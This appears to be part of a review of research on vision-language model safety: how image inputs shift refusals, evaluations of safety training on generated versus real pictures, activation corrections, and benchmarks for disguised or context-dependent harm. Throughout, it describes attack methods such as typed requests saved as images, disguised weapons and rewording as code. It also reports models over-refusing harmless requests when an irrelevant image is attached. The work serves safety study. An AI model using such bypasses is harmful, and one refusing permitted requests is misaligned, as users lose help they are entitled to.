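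The averages for the second group hide some differences between individual photographs. On average, those models resisted both versions of 741 photographs and were misled by both versions of 201. Only the handwriting misled them in another 124, and only the digital text did in 96. Digital text is therefore a good substitute for handwriting when estimating an overall rate, but less reliable for predicting whether a particular photograph will mislead a model.

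The drop in accuracy depended much more on the model than on whether the word on the note was handwritten or digital. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 3 points with handwriting and 5 with digital text, while an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaVA lost 59 and 54 points. Across the 12 models, the largest difference between handwriting and digital text was 13 points, in Gemma 3 12B.

These results concern object recognition, and none of the words was a harmful request. They are still relevant to safety tests that save a typed request as a picture, because they suggest that models that answer in words respond similarly to digital and photographed text. The experiment did not test whether a model would refuse a handwritten request as often as a typed one. The rest of the scene was also a photograph in every version, so only the kind of text differed.

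### Safety training on generated pictures

The comparisons so far tested finished models. A developer whose only training pictures are generated needs to know whether the training will work on real photographs.

Ding and colleagues' MIS dataset provides some of the best evidence. Alongside the test cases, they made 4,000 training examples with generated pictures. In each, the model learned to describe the pictures, explain why the request was dangerous and give a safe answer. They added 500 ordinary questions from another dataset to preserve general skills, and called the method MIRage. The table compares four models before and after this training, using the generated test cases with visible danger and the 100 real ones:

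| Model | Attack success, generated | Failures removed | Attack success, real | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.0% → 1.7% | 98.1% | 81% → 1% | 98.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 94.9% → 1.9% | 98.0% | 86% → 1% | 98.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.3% → 1.6% | 98.1% | 73% → 2% | 97.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 80.1% → 0.2% | 99.7% | 76% → 0% | 100% |

Subtracting the effects gives a generalisation gap of 4 to 9 points, but only because the models were already somewhat safer on real pictures and had less room to improve. There is almost no gap in the share of failures removed. With only 100 real cases, though, a measured rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

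All the harmful training examples had generated pictures, so the models could have learned to warn whenever a picture looked generated. The result on real pictures also counts against this shortcut, because a model that relied on it would have failed on them, and none of the four did.

A model could also be using other shortcuts, such as recognising the test format. The generated and real test cases all contain two pictures and a request that refers to objects "in the image", and every case is harmful. A model that gave a warning in response to this format alone would therefore score perfectly on both sets. Including harmless pairs of real and generated pictures in the same format would have tested for this.

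Results on MSSBench, a benchmark built by other researchers, suggest that the format did matter. It asks the same harmless-sounding question with different pictures, some of which make the situation dangerous. After MIRage training, InternVL2.5-8B handled nearly every case in MIS, whether the pictures were real or generated, but it responded correctly to only 40% of the dangerous situations in MSSBench, up from 3% before training. Its accuracy in the safe situations fell from 99.7% to 87.7%.

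#### Twelve visual styles

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the training pictures directly in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*. They generated pictures of threatening scenes, such as dark rooms full of surveillance screens, and trained a model to answer neutral questions about them, such as "What does this image show?", without using any refusals. They hypothesised that repeated exposure to such scenes makes the model more cautious in general.

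Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained in 12 separate runs, each with 50 pictures in a single style, to test whether picture style mattered. Each trained model was then tested on FigStep, a benchmark of harmful requests typed out and saved as images. The attack success rate was 35.6% for the original model and between 11.2% and 13.7% after training on any of the styles. It was 12.8% with photorealistic pictures and 12.6% with abstract ones.

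The choice of language model used to write the prompts for the image generator and the answers to the neutral questions made a much larger difference. The attack success rate fell to 12.0% with GPT-4o mini, but only to 22.2% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 22.8% with GPT-5 and 28.8% with Gemini 3 Pro. Yang and colleagues think GPT-4o mini did best because its short, concrete prompts produced more clearly threatening pictures. But each model also wrote the answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the text.

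The method also lowered the attack success rate on FigStep for other model families. With 60 training pictures, the rate fell from 37.0% to 7.2% for Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) and from 49.8% to 17.6% for Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion). With the full set of 700 pictures, it fell from 32.4% to 5.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 78.4% to 14.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

This is good evidence that style made little difference to the FigStep score, but FigStep can't show whether the training carries over from one kind of picture to another, because its images contain only text and are unlike both the photorealistic scenes and the abstract art used in training. A test with photographs of weapons could give a different result, because the photorealistic training set would be much closer to the test images than the abstract set would.

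All the training pictures were generated, including the photorealistic ones, so the experiment doesn't cover real photographs either. It also didn't include a model trained on neutral questions about harmless pictures. If that model had improved just as much, the improvement would have come from the fine-tuning itself, and the content of the pictures would have mattered as little as their style.

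### Driving models trained in a simulator

Research on self-driving cars directly compares training on rendered scenes with training on real ones. It concerns robustness, meaning how well a model keeps working when conditions change, rather than alignment, since the models plan a route and have no harmful requests to refuse.

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, compared two public versions of the driving model TransFuser. Both have the same architecture, but one was trained in CARLA, a driving simulator, and the other on real driving data. They gave both models recorded frames from four cities. When they darkened or compressed the frames, the simulator-trained model's plans changed 1.5 to 4.9 times as much as the other model's. Its plans were also less stable from one frame to the next, by a factor of 8.6 to 10.3.

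The two versions were also trained on different roads and driving behaviour, so the realism of the pictures may explain only part of the difference. A second pair of models, based on the UniAD architecture, differed far less, by a factor of 1.13. Random variation between runs was large for that pair, so the figure is hard to interpret, but it is still a reason not to treat the TransFuser result as typical.

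Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the simulator-trained TransFuser on real frames and checked whether it caught up:

- The average distance between the planned path and the path that the human driver took fell from 8.0 to 1.4 metres.
- With 20,000 frames, training closed 75% of the gap in stability from one frame to the next.
- With only 1,000 frames, the model became more sensitive to altered pictures, by a factor of 2.4 for darkened frames and 3.4 for compressed ones. The gap to the model trained on real data grew to between 3.0 and 4.7 times its original size.

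A small amount of real data therefore improved the model's ordinary performance while making it more fragile. ReCogDrive, a driving model that includes a language model, did not become more sensitive in this way. After training on 20,000 frames, its responses to altered pictures fell to between a third and just over half of their original size. But part of that fall occurred because its plans had come to depend less on the picture, which the researchers found by replacing the picture with a plain grey frame and measuring how much the plan changed.

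Tests on recorded data missed a further failure. Another model had completed all five of its trips on a real 143-metre route. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,667 samples of local driving, its error on recordings fell, but it drifted out of its lane on both of its trips on the real route.

Safety training might have similar side effects. Suppose a developer adds a few hundred photographs of weapons to a training set of renders, and the attack success rate on clear photographs falls. The model could still have become worse at handling dark or heavily compressed photographs, or it could be relying less on the picture and refusing because of the words. The driving results don't show that either would happen, but the developer could easily check for the first problem by darkening the test photographs and for the second by replacing them with a grey image.

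### When the kind of image matters

The kind of image matters most clearly for small, specialised models trained on only one kind. NSFW_Detector, MultiHeaded and the simulator-trained TransFuser all did worse on the kind missing from their training. Starting with a general-purpose encoder didn't prevent this. NSFW_Detector is a simple classifier on top of CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, yet it lost more accuracy on generated images than NudeNet, which was trained from scratch.

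Whether pictures are rendered, generated or photographed seems to matter less for vision-language models that learn to respond to what a picture shows. MIRage training worked about equally well on generated and real pictures, and the cube training on Hunyuan3D-2, which used renders, worked on a mixture of photographs and other pictures. One plausible reason is that the training answers in MIRage describe the objects and explain the danger. A camera has the same description in a photograph as in a generated picture, so relying on the medium would do little to help the model write it. Comparing training on these answers with training on short refusals to the same pictures would test this directly, but Ding and colleagues didn't do so.

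Poor legibility can be mistaken for an effect of the medium, and it doesn't always make a model seem safer. A model that can't recognise a weapon in a dark photograph may fail to refuse. Asking it to name the object in a separate conversation would show whether recognition or safety training had failed. For handwriting, the developer could ask the model to copy out the text.

The evidence on over-refusal is much weaker, because MIS and MemeSafetyBench used only harmful requests when comparing real and generated pictures. Neither comparison can show whether models refuse harmless photographs more often than harmless generated pictures.

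## When safety learned on text meets an image

A model that answers questions about images usually contains a language model that learned from text alone to refuse dangerous requests. D'Incà and colleagues explain that developers then add little safety training with images. The refusals therefore have to carry over from text to images, which is a bigger change of input than from renders to photographs.

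### How a picture reaches the language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary is fixed and each token has its own vector, so safety training on text covers only sequences of those vectors. A picture instead reaches the language model as visual tokens, which are vectors from the image encoder and the projection layer, and the model processes them together with the text. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, turns a blank 512 × 512 pixel image into 256 visual tokens.

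Visual tokens don't have to match any word in the vocabulary. A photo of a knuckle duster may give the language model enough information to name the object, yet produce activations unlike those from the words "knuckle duster". If refusals depend on activations familiar from text training, the model may recognise the weapon and still explain how to cast one. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work that attributes the failure to the projection, which places the image's activations outside the region where the safety mechanism works.

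There are two simpler explanations. Training on pictures might have made the language model forget its refusals, or the model might not recognise what a picture shows. An experiment by Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, counts against both. They used 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model didn't need in order to answer. The table shows how often two versions of LLaVA-1.5 gave an unsafe reply:

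| Input | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Request and a caption of the picture | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Request and a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% |
| Request and the picture | 61.5% | 31.8% |

The same weights refused nearly every request when it was given as text, so the models were still able to refuse. The pictures contained nothing harmful that the models could have missed, and a blank image had almost the same effect. But the size of the gap depends on the requests. With 330 prompts written to get past refusals, the smaller model's unsafe rate was 12.7% for text alone and 21.5% with a picture.

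### Movement towards the safe side

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined how images affect the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They prepared two versions of each request with roughly the same meaning, one with an image and one with a caption in its place. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier on the activations to separate safe requests from unsafe ones.

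The classifier was about 90% accurate in the middle layers on the versions with captions. On the versions with pictures, the same classifier was about 60% accurate, mainly because it labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe. Adding a picture had moved the activations towards the safe side.

A uniform shift can't be the whole explanation. If every picture shifted the activations by the same amount, a new classifier trained on the picture versions would do as well as the one trained on captions. It reached only about 65%, so the pictures had also made the activations for safe and unsafe requests harder to separate.

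To correct the movement, Zou and colleagues split it into two parts. Let *s* be the average activation for safe captioned requests minus the average for unsafe ones. It points towards safety, so it runs the opposite way to a refusal direction. For one request, the movement caused by the picture is

*m* = *x*(image) − *x*(caption)

where *x* is the activation of the last token at a given layer. The part of the movement along the line between unsafe and safe is

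*p* = ((*m* · *s*) / ‖*s*‖²) *s*

The remainder, *m* − *p*, should contain the visual information. Their method, ShiftDC, removes only *p*:

corrected activation = *x*(image) − *p*

As an invented example, suppose an activation has only two numbers and *s* = (2, 0), so a higher first number means safer. The caption gives (−3, 1) and the picture gives (1, 4), so the movement from caption to picture is (4, 3). ShiftDC subtracts (4, 0), the part of that movement along *s*, from the picture's activation. The result is (−3, 4), which has the caption's first number and the picture's second.

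The table shows attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench before and after the correction:

| Model | Text only | Generated picture | Typed text as an image | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 45.4% → 38.0% | 69.3% → 39.7% | 70.5% → 43.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2% | 37.8% → 30.1% | 60.5% → 32.1% | 58.4% → 34.6% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7% | 48.0% → 40.5% | 72.0% → 43.3% | 72.4% → 44.6% |
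| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6% | 43.3% → 37.1% | 69.0% → 41.7% | 69.7% → 46.2% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2% | 49.3% → 43.0% | 74.4% → 45.4% | 76.4% → 46.1% |

ShiftDC brought every rate below the text-only level. But the large increases it reversed came from images containing words. Three of the five models were slightly safer with wordless generated pictures than with text alone, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The remaining rates look high partly because the scoring checked only for refusal phrases.

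The correction also depends heavily on the caption. Subtracting *p* gives the activation the same position along *s* as the captioned request, so the picture affects that position only through the caption. If the model describes a jewelled knuckle duster as "a gold ornament", ShiftDC places the request where that harmless description belongs. On ordinary picture questions, ShiftDC barely changed the models' scores and raised false alarms by at most 1.6 percentage points, but these questions were not hard negatives.

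The earlier method by Liu, Shang and colleagues, called CMRM, needs no caption. It uses the activations for the request alone, *h*(text), and for the request with a meaningless image, *h*(blank):

corrected activation = *h*(image) + α (*h*(text) − *h*(blank))

This removes the whole effect of attaching an image, including any part unrelated to safety. On the 1,110 requests, it lowered the smaller LLaVA model's unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15%, while accuracy on a science test fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. Fine-tuning on VLGuard gave slightly lower unsafe rates, of 0.2% to 2.0%, but required training. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that corrections like ShiftDC are limited because they treat the visual distortion in isolation, even though text and image jointly shape the unsafe activations.

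#### Newer models lean the other way

D'Incà and colleagues found the opposite tendency in Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B, whose activations for images leaned towards refusal whether or not the image was safe. At most layers, strengthening a refusal direction taken from text made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. At one layer of Gemma 3, however, it made the model refuse 96.4% of safe inputs.

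Their remedy resembles CMRM. They average the activations for a set of randomly coloured images, subtract that average from every input, and strengthen refusal only if the result still leans towards refusal. Safe and unsafe images then separate much better, and the method needs no unsafe images for training. It also worked on video, where they report a gain of 59.4% in refusals of jailbreak requests for Qwen3-VL.

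The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because Zou and colleagues compared each picture with its own caption, while D'Incà and colleagues measured the angle between an activation and the refusal direction. Both found that the presence of an image alone affects activations along the safety line. Models also differ in how cleanly they separate refusing from answering. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) examined cases where a cautious instruction led models to decline ordinary questions, and found a clear separation in Qwen3-VL but a large overlap in Phi-3-Vision.

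### One blank image for every request

In the blank-image experiments mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues studied the models' behaviour rather than their activations. They compared replies to requests sent with and without a white canvas. The canvas was the same file each time, so it carried no information about the request. They tested four models hosted on company servers and seven open-weight models that they ran themselves without an added safety filter.

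The borderline requests in the table are harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each figure is based on 100 requests.

| Model | Borderline requests refused | Attack success, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
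| **Open-weight** | | |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53% → 82% | 2% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72% → 80% | 2% → 2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4% → 13% | – |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% → 2% | 37% → 76% |

On three of the four hosted models, refusals of borderline requests rose by 23 to 51 points. Neutral instructions were mostly unaffected, although Flash-Lite's refusals of them rose from 1% to 14%.

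The first set of borderline requests covered only deception and harassment, because Zhang and colleagues had taken them from the top of a file sorted by topic. They repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 requests from ten topics, including privacy, self-harm and violence. Refusals rose by 52, 36 and 35 percentage points, and they rose on every topic in every model. Claude's refusal rate on deception requests went from 7% to 87%.

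#### Colour, content and size

Other irrelevant images had similar effects. A line drawing of a rabbit raised refusals by 31 to 52 points on the same three models. To find out which features mattered, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of irrelevant images:

- On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a black canvas produced 22 points more refusals than a white one of the same size.
- An image of a typed sentence about a mountain landscape produced 30 points more than a blank image of the same size on Flash-Lite and 28 points more on Claude. On GPT-4o mini, the difference was 1 point.
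- On Qwen3-VL-8B, enlarging a blank canvas from 256 × 256 to 1,536 × 1,536 pixels added 16 points.

The content and size results held in repeat tests with other files. The colour result can't be checked this way, because every plain black canvas of a given size is the same picture.

If a developer tests a model on small renders and large phone photos, a difference in refusals could come from the number of pixels alone. Resizing both sets to the same dimensions would remove that cause.

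#### Input length, wording and servers

An image adds tokens, so the models might refuse more often only because the input is longer. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B by padding the requests with harmless filler text. Adding about 2,310 tokens of text left the refusal rate at 54%, the same as without padding. A canvas that added almost the same number of tokens raised it to 86%.

Attaching an image raised refusals on Qwen3-VL-8B by 20 points even when a system message mentioned an image both with and without one attached, so the word "image" alone does not explain the increase. Twenty requests changed from answered to refused, and none changed the other way.

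On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the canvas alone had no effect, but adding a message to ignore it raised refusals from 15% to 47%. In tests without an image, a short instruction to respond to the text raised refusals from 14% to 24%, and a sentence telling the model to disregard any attached file brought them to 40%. Changing "file" to "image" made almost no difference. On the other three hosted models, telling the model to ignore the canvas removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase.

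The hosting company's software could also have caused the effect, for instance through a hidden filter. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma 3 12B both through a commercial host and on their own server. Refusal rates differed by no more than 3 points between the two, and the canvas raised refusals by 7 points on both. But the effect on Gemma was small, so this test can't rule out that hosting contributes to the much larger effects on Claude or GPT-4o mini. Qwen3-VL-8B is better evidence that the model itself can be responsible, because its refusals rose by 28 to 32 points in three runs on the researchers' own server.

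Zhang and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL-8B for closer study because it showed the largest effect among five open-weight models. The repeated runs make a chance result unlikely, but the findings on size and input length may not apply to other models.

#### Fewer harmful answers on some models, more on others

The blank image also reduced attack success, from 18% to zero on Claude but by only 5 points on GPT-4o mini and 6 points on Flash-Lite. The reduction on GPT-4o mini was not statistically significant. If 1% of requests are harmful, a harmful answer would have to be 280 to 670 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless request, depending on the model, for the extra caution to be worthwhile.

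Qwen3-VL-8B answered so few of the harmful requests that the canvas had almost nothing to prevent, so Zhang and colleagues tried a different set of 100 harmful requests in four forms. The canvas lowered attack success from 17% to 7% for plain wording and from 52% to 40% for requests rewritten as set theory. For requests written as computer code, it rose from 63% to 73%, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The canvas's effect seemed to depend on how the request was written.

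The blank image made Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B much less safe. The LLaVA result agrees with the older experiments, in which a blank image greatly raised the same model's unsafe rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the older findings and their own reflect one effect whose direction depends on the model. This is plausible, but they did not examine activations. The leaning that D'Incà and colleagues found in newer models doesn't settle the question either, because it was strongest in a small Gemma 3 model, and the blank image only modestly increased refusals in a larger one.

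#### Whether the extra caution is reasonable

The extra caution could be sensible if people attach images to risky requests more often than to harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues had no data on real users, so they could not check this. They argue that such caution should apply equally to all uninformative images, but the models do not treat these images alike.

That argument shows that the caution is badly calibrated, but it doesn't rule out a sensible origin. Training on real risks in pictures could have taught the models a crude association between images and risk, which a blank canvas also triggers.

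The experiments did not include natural photographs or complex scenes. A photograph contains far more detail than a blank canvas, and image content increased refusals on two models, so photographs might have a larger effect. They might have a smaller effect if the model can tell that the picture is harmless. Attaching the same photograph of an empty kitchen table to every request would test this without changing the rest of the design.

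### Safety that carries over to other kinds of input

Refusal training can carry over to a different kind of harm when it includes the right answer format. Gatys and Palaskar (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models to answer harmful requests about pictures either in words or by marking a point or box on the picture. The models refused 31 to 59 percentage points less often when asked for a mark. Fine-tuning two of the models raised their refusal rates on harmful marking requests by 77 to 95 percentage points on two benchmarks, and by 64 to 85 on a third that covered a different kind of harm and was not part of the training.

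Guard models, which are filters and not model-level alignment, provide a more direct test of transfer between kinds of input. For *OMNIGUARD* (2025), Zhu, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts text, images, video and audio. In one experiment, they left out each kind of input in turn and tested the guard on it. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, with averages for the original model calculated from the paper's main tests:

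| Kind of input tested | Original model | Guard trained without it | Guards trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 84.7 | 88.1 |
| Image | 56.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| Video | 66.5 | 76.6 | 78.9 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 65.1 | 64.6 |

Training on the other three kinds of input gave most of the benefit, and all of it for audio. Zhu and colleagues report averages of 79.4 for unfamiliar inputs and 81.8 for familiar ones, excluding audio. Including audio changes the averages to 75.8 and 77.5, which narrows the gap from 2.4 to 1.7.

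The comparison with the original model is only approximate, especially for text. The full guard scored 77.2 on text in the main tests, well below the 88.1 here, so the two sets of text scores are apparently not comparable. The original model had also learned to process all four kinds of input before this training, so it may already have represented spoken and written threats in similar ways. The guard would then have needed to learn only which content to flag. A model without that earlier training might show much less transfer.

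Zhu and colleagues also compared training a guard on safety labels alone with training it on labels and written explanations. On tests that combined text with video or audio, training with explanations made the guard more accurate than the original model, while training on labels alone made it less accurate. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for MIRage's success on real photographs.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, tested the opposite direction, from images to text. They trained a guard on 1.5 million examples that all included an image, then tested it on text alone. Its F1 averaged 83.7 across four tests, compared with 82.5 for Qwen3Guard, the best guard built for text. Most of that lead came from one test, where the new guard scored 72.4 and Qwen3Guard 64.3. Qwen3Guard was ahead on two of the others.

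This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. Most of the training examples contained a written request as well as a picture, and many also contained a written reply, so the guard was trained on plenty of harmful text. Qwen3Guard was one of three models that labelled those requests and replies, so the new guard was trained partly on labels from the text filter it later outperformed. The new guard was also built on Qwen3-VL-8B, which already contained a capable language model. The main results don't include a score for Qwen3-VL-8B before the guard training, so they can't show how much of the 83.7 came from that training.

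## Harm that is disguised or visible only in context

A guard trained on images can flag a typed threat because the threat is plain in both forms. Other harmful inputs contain no plain threat, and they fall into three groups:

- **Disguised object:** the dangerous thing is in the picture but looks like something else, such as the knuckle duster made to look like jewellery.
- **Harmful combination:** the picture and the words are each harmless, but together they suggest harm. An example is a photo of a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like".
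- **Dangerous situation:** the user means no harm, but something in the picture makes the obvious answer dangerous. Someone might ask for directions to a street while the photo shows that the road is flooded.

To respond safely, a model has to recognise what the input shows, judge that it is harmful, and act on that judgement. Any of these steps can fail:

| Case | Recognising fails | Judging fails | Acting fails |
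|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised object | The model takes the weapon for a pendant | It detects the finger holes but treats the object as decoration | It identifies a weapon and builds it anyway |
| Harmful combination | It misses that the roof is high | It rates the picture and the words separately and finds both harmless | It identifies a risk of suicide but replies cheerfully |
| Dangerous situation | It misses the water | It describes the water but doesn't connect it with the journey | It mentions the flood but still gives directions through it |

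The remedy depends on the step. More refusal training won't help a model that can't see the finger holes.

For disguised objects, the image-to-3D study suggests that different safeguards fail at different steps. Before the cube training, Hunyuan3D-2 built about equally dangerous shapes from plain and disguised pictures, so it had picked up the geometry. The lag on disguised pictures after training looks like a failure to connect that geometry with the cube. The input filter may have failed at an earlier step. Liu and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the filter and found that disguises shifted its attention from a weapon's working parts to eye-catching but irrelevant areas. Such attention maps are only a rough guide to what drives a decision.

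### Recognition and judgement measured separately

Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, tested the first two steps separately on eight vision-language models. They matched unsafe pictures from UnsafeBench to 75 concepts, such as swastikas, assault and cyberbullying. Three experts checked 3,750 possible matches and kept 1,567.

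To measure recognition, the researchers asked each model to choose the right label for a picture from four options, three of which were unrelated unsafe concepts. To measure judgement, they asked five questions such as "Is this image safe for viewing on social media?" They then repeated these questions with a blank image and the concept named in words.

| | Right label chosen | Picture judged unsafe | Named concept judged unsafe |
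|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 93% | 37% | 94.5% |
| Range across eight models | 45–97% | 14–70% | 81–95% |

Five of the models chose the right label at least 90% of the time. LLaVA-7B usually matched a picture to its concept and nearly always called the concept unsafe when given its name, yet it judged most of the pictures safe. This suggests that judgement fails more often than recognition.

The recognition test was easier than real use, however, because the correct words were among the options. In one case, LLaVA-7B described a person with a laptop but did not mention the insult written in the picture. A model might choose "cyberbullying" from a list but not identify it unprompted, which would still be a failure of recognition. The researchers also excluded a third of the recognition replies because the model refused or did not choose an option, whereas they counted refusals as correct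 in the judgement test.

#### Training on these pictures

Qu and colleagues then trained LLaVA-7B on 80% of the unsafe pictures and an equal number of harmless ones from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. They compared three methods: copying fixed written answers, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and longer answers. They tested the models on the remaining pictures and on SMID, a separate database of morally positive and negative images.

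| Training | Accuracy, same kind of pictures | Accuracy, SMID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 67.4% |
| Fixed answers | 97.7% | 63.0% |
| Preference optimisation | 64.8% | 58.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.3% | 71.8% |

Training on fixed answers raised accuracy by 24.1 points on the familiar kind of picture but lowered it by 4.4 points on SMID, a generalisation gap of 28.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on both, though by less on the familiar pictures, and its gap was 12.3 points.

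All the unsafe training pictures came from UnsafeBench and all the harmless ones from ImageNet, so a model could have learned to tell the two collections apart rather than to recognise harm. Some of the gap may also come from a different definition of harm, because SMID includes subjects such as inequality.

### A picture and a sentence that are harmful together

The rooftop example comes from *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 8,187 pairs of text and real web images. People labelled the image, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline material mentions a harmful subject for a legitimate purpose, such as education, and a model should answer it. Of the 27 possible combinations of labels, 17 occurred.

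The study tested seventeen models, and for five of them it reports accuracy on each combination. These five were right about 90% of the time when the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe. When the picture and the text were safe separately but unsafe together, accuracy was only about 20% to 55%. The models also often made the opposite mistake, flagging a harmless or borderline pair because one part looked unsafe. For example, a model could wrongly flag a question about a historical event because the picture showed violence.

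The best of the seventeen models had an F1 score of 74.6% for separating unsafe pairs from the rest, compared with 91% for people. The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, so current models may do better.

Palaskar and colleagues contrast these scores with much higher ones on older benchmarks. GPT-4o, for example, scored 96.8% on MM-SafetyBench and 54.1% on VLSU. MM-SafetyBench contained only harmful pairs, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. A model that flagged everything would score about 49% on VLSU, where a third of the pairs are unsafe. Much of GPT-4o's drop may therefore reflect false alarms that MM-SafetyBench could not detect.

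#### Errors with both parts classified correctly

In 34% of the errors on pairs in the study's main breakdown, the model had classified both the picture and the text correctly. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that the models can't combine the two, and that weak image encoders can't explain these errors.

The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is too strong. A model could correctly label the rooftop photo "safe" without detecting that the roof is high, so a correct label for each part doesn't prove that the model recognised everything that mattered. In the other 66% of errors, the model had misclassified at least one part, so combining the parts was not the only problem.

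The researchers also told five models to describe the picture, summarise the text and then assess the two together. This raised F1 on the three-label task from 45.8% to 54.4% for GPT-4o and from 42.3% to 51.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The three stronger models' scores changed by at most about 1 point. Some weaker models can apparently combine picture and text better when told to, but the instruction did not bring any model close to human performance.

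#### Refusals that depend on the instructions

In a separate experiment on how two models acted, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe pairs and 62.4% of borderline ones when the instruction stressed harmlessness. When the instruction stressed helpfulness, it refused 53.9% and 10.4%. The helpfulness instruction separated unsafe from borderline pairs better, by 44 points instead of 28, but the model answered nearly half of the unsafe requests.

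Qwen2.5-VL-32B did worse on both groups with the helpful instruction, refusing fewer unsafe pairs (57.5%, down from 71.2%) and more borderline ones (30.7%, up from 23.4%). Testing with only one set of instructions could therefore give a misleading picture of how well a model's safety generalises.

### Benchmarks whose text gives the harm away

If a user sends a photo of a knuckle duster and asks "How do I make a knuckle duster?", a model can refuse without using the photo, but it needs the photo if the question is "How do I make this?" Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLSBench* that many safety benchmarks are full of questions a model can refuse from the text alone, so a high score doesn't show that a model can detect harm in pictures.

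They tested this on four benchmarks by giving a judge model each pair and then the text alone. On SafeBench, the judge found 54.8% of the pairs unsafe, and for 54.4% it also found the text alone unsafe. The difference was less than 1 percentage point on all four benchmarks.

A judge that mostly ignored pictures would produce the same result. The judge used here flagged only 30.9% of the pairs in another benchmark, so it may have missed harm that was visible only in the picture. The researchers also used GPT-4o as a second judge, but their training experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing a judge's two verdicts.

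For that experiment, they built VLSBench, which has 2,241 harmful pairs with harmless-sounding text. Some of the pictures are generated and others come from existing collections. They then compared models trained to respond safely to text alone with models trained on pictures and text. The table shows how often each model refused or gave a suitable warning:

| Model and training | SafeBench | VLSBench |
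|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 50.6% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | 96.4% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, pictures and text | 99.2% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 87.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 98.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, pictures and text | 100% | 78.4% |

Text-only training looks almost as good as training with pictures on SafeBench, but it is clearly worse for both models on VLSBench, which supports the main argument. For LLaVA, though, even training with pictures left nearly four in five responses unsafe.

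The Qwen result is more surprising. Text-only training gave 83% as much improvement as training with pictures, even though the questions in VLSBench sound harmless. Safety learned from text may have carried over to the pictures, or the model may have started warning about almost everything. VLSBench can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't pair its harmful examples with harmless ones.

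There is some evidence that the training also weakened general performance. On MM-Vet, a general test of questions about pictures, Qwen's score fell from 53.8 to 46.5 after text-only training and to 30.3 after training with pictures, the method that looked safest on VLSBench.

### Everyday dangers

The flooded road example comes from SaLAD, a benchmark that Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *When Helpers Become Hazards*. It has 1,070 dangerous and 943 harmless examples from areas of daily life such as food, travel, sport and health. All the pictures are real, and the annotators checked that nobody could reasonably infer the danger from the text alone.

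To pass a dangerous example, a model must identify the risk and explain it, so a refusal alone counts as a failure. This criterion is stricter than the one behind an attack success rate, but it is reasonable here because refusing to give directions doesn't tell the user that the road is flooded. Across 18 models, the average pass rate on dangerous examples was 30.65%, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 57.2%. Most models passed at least 94% of the harmless examples.

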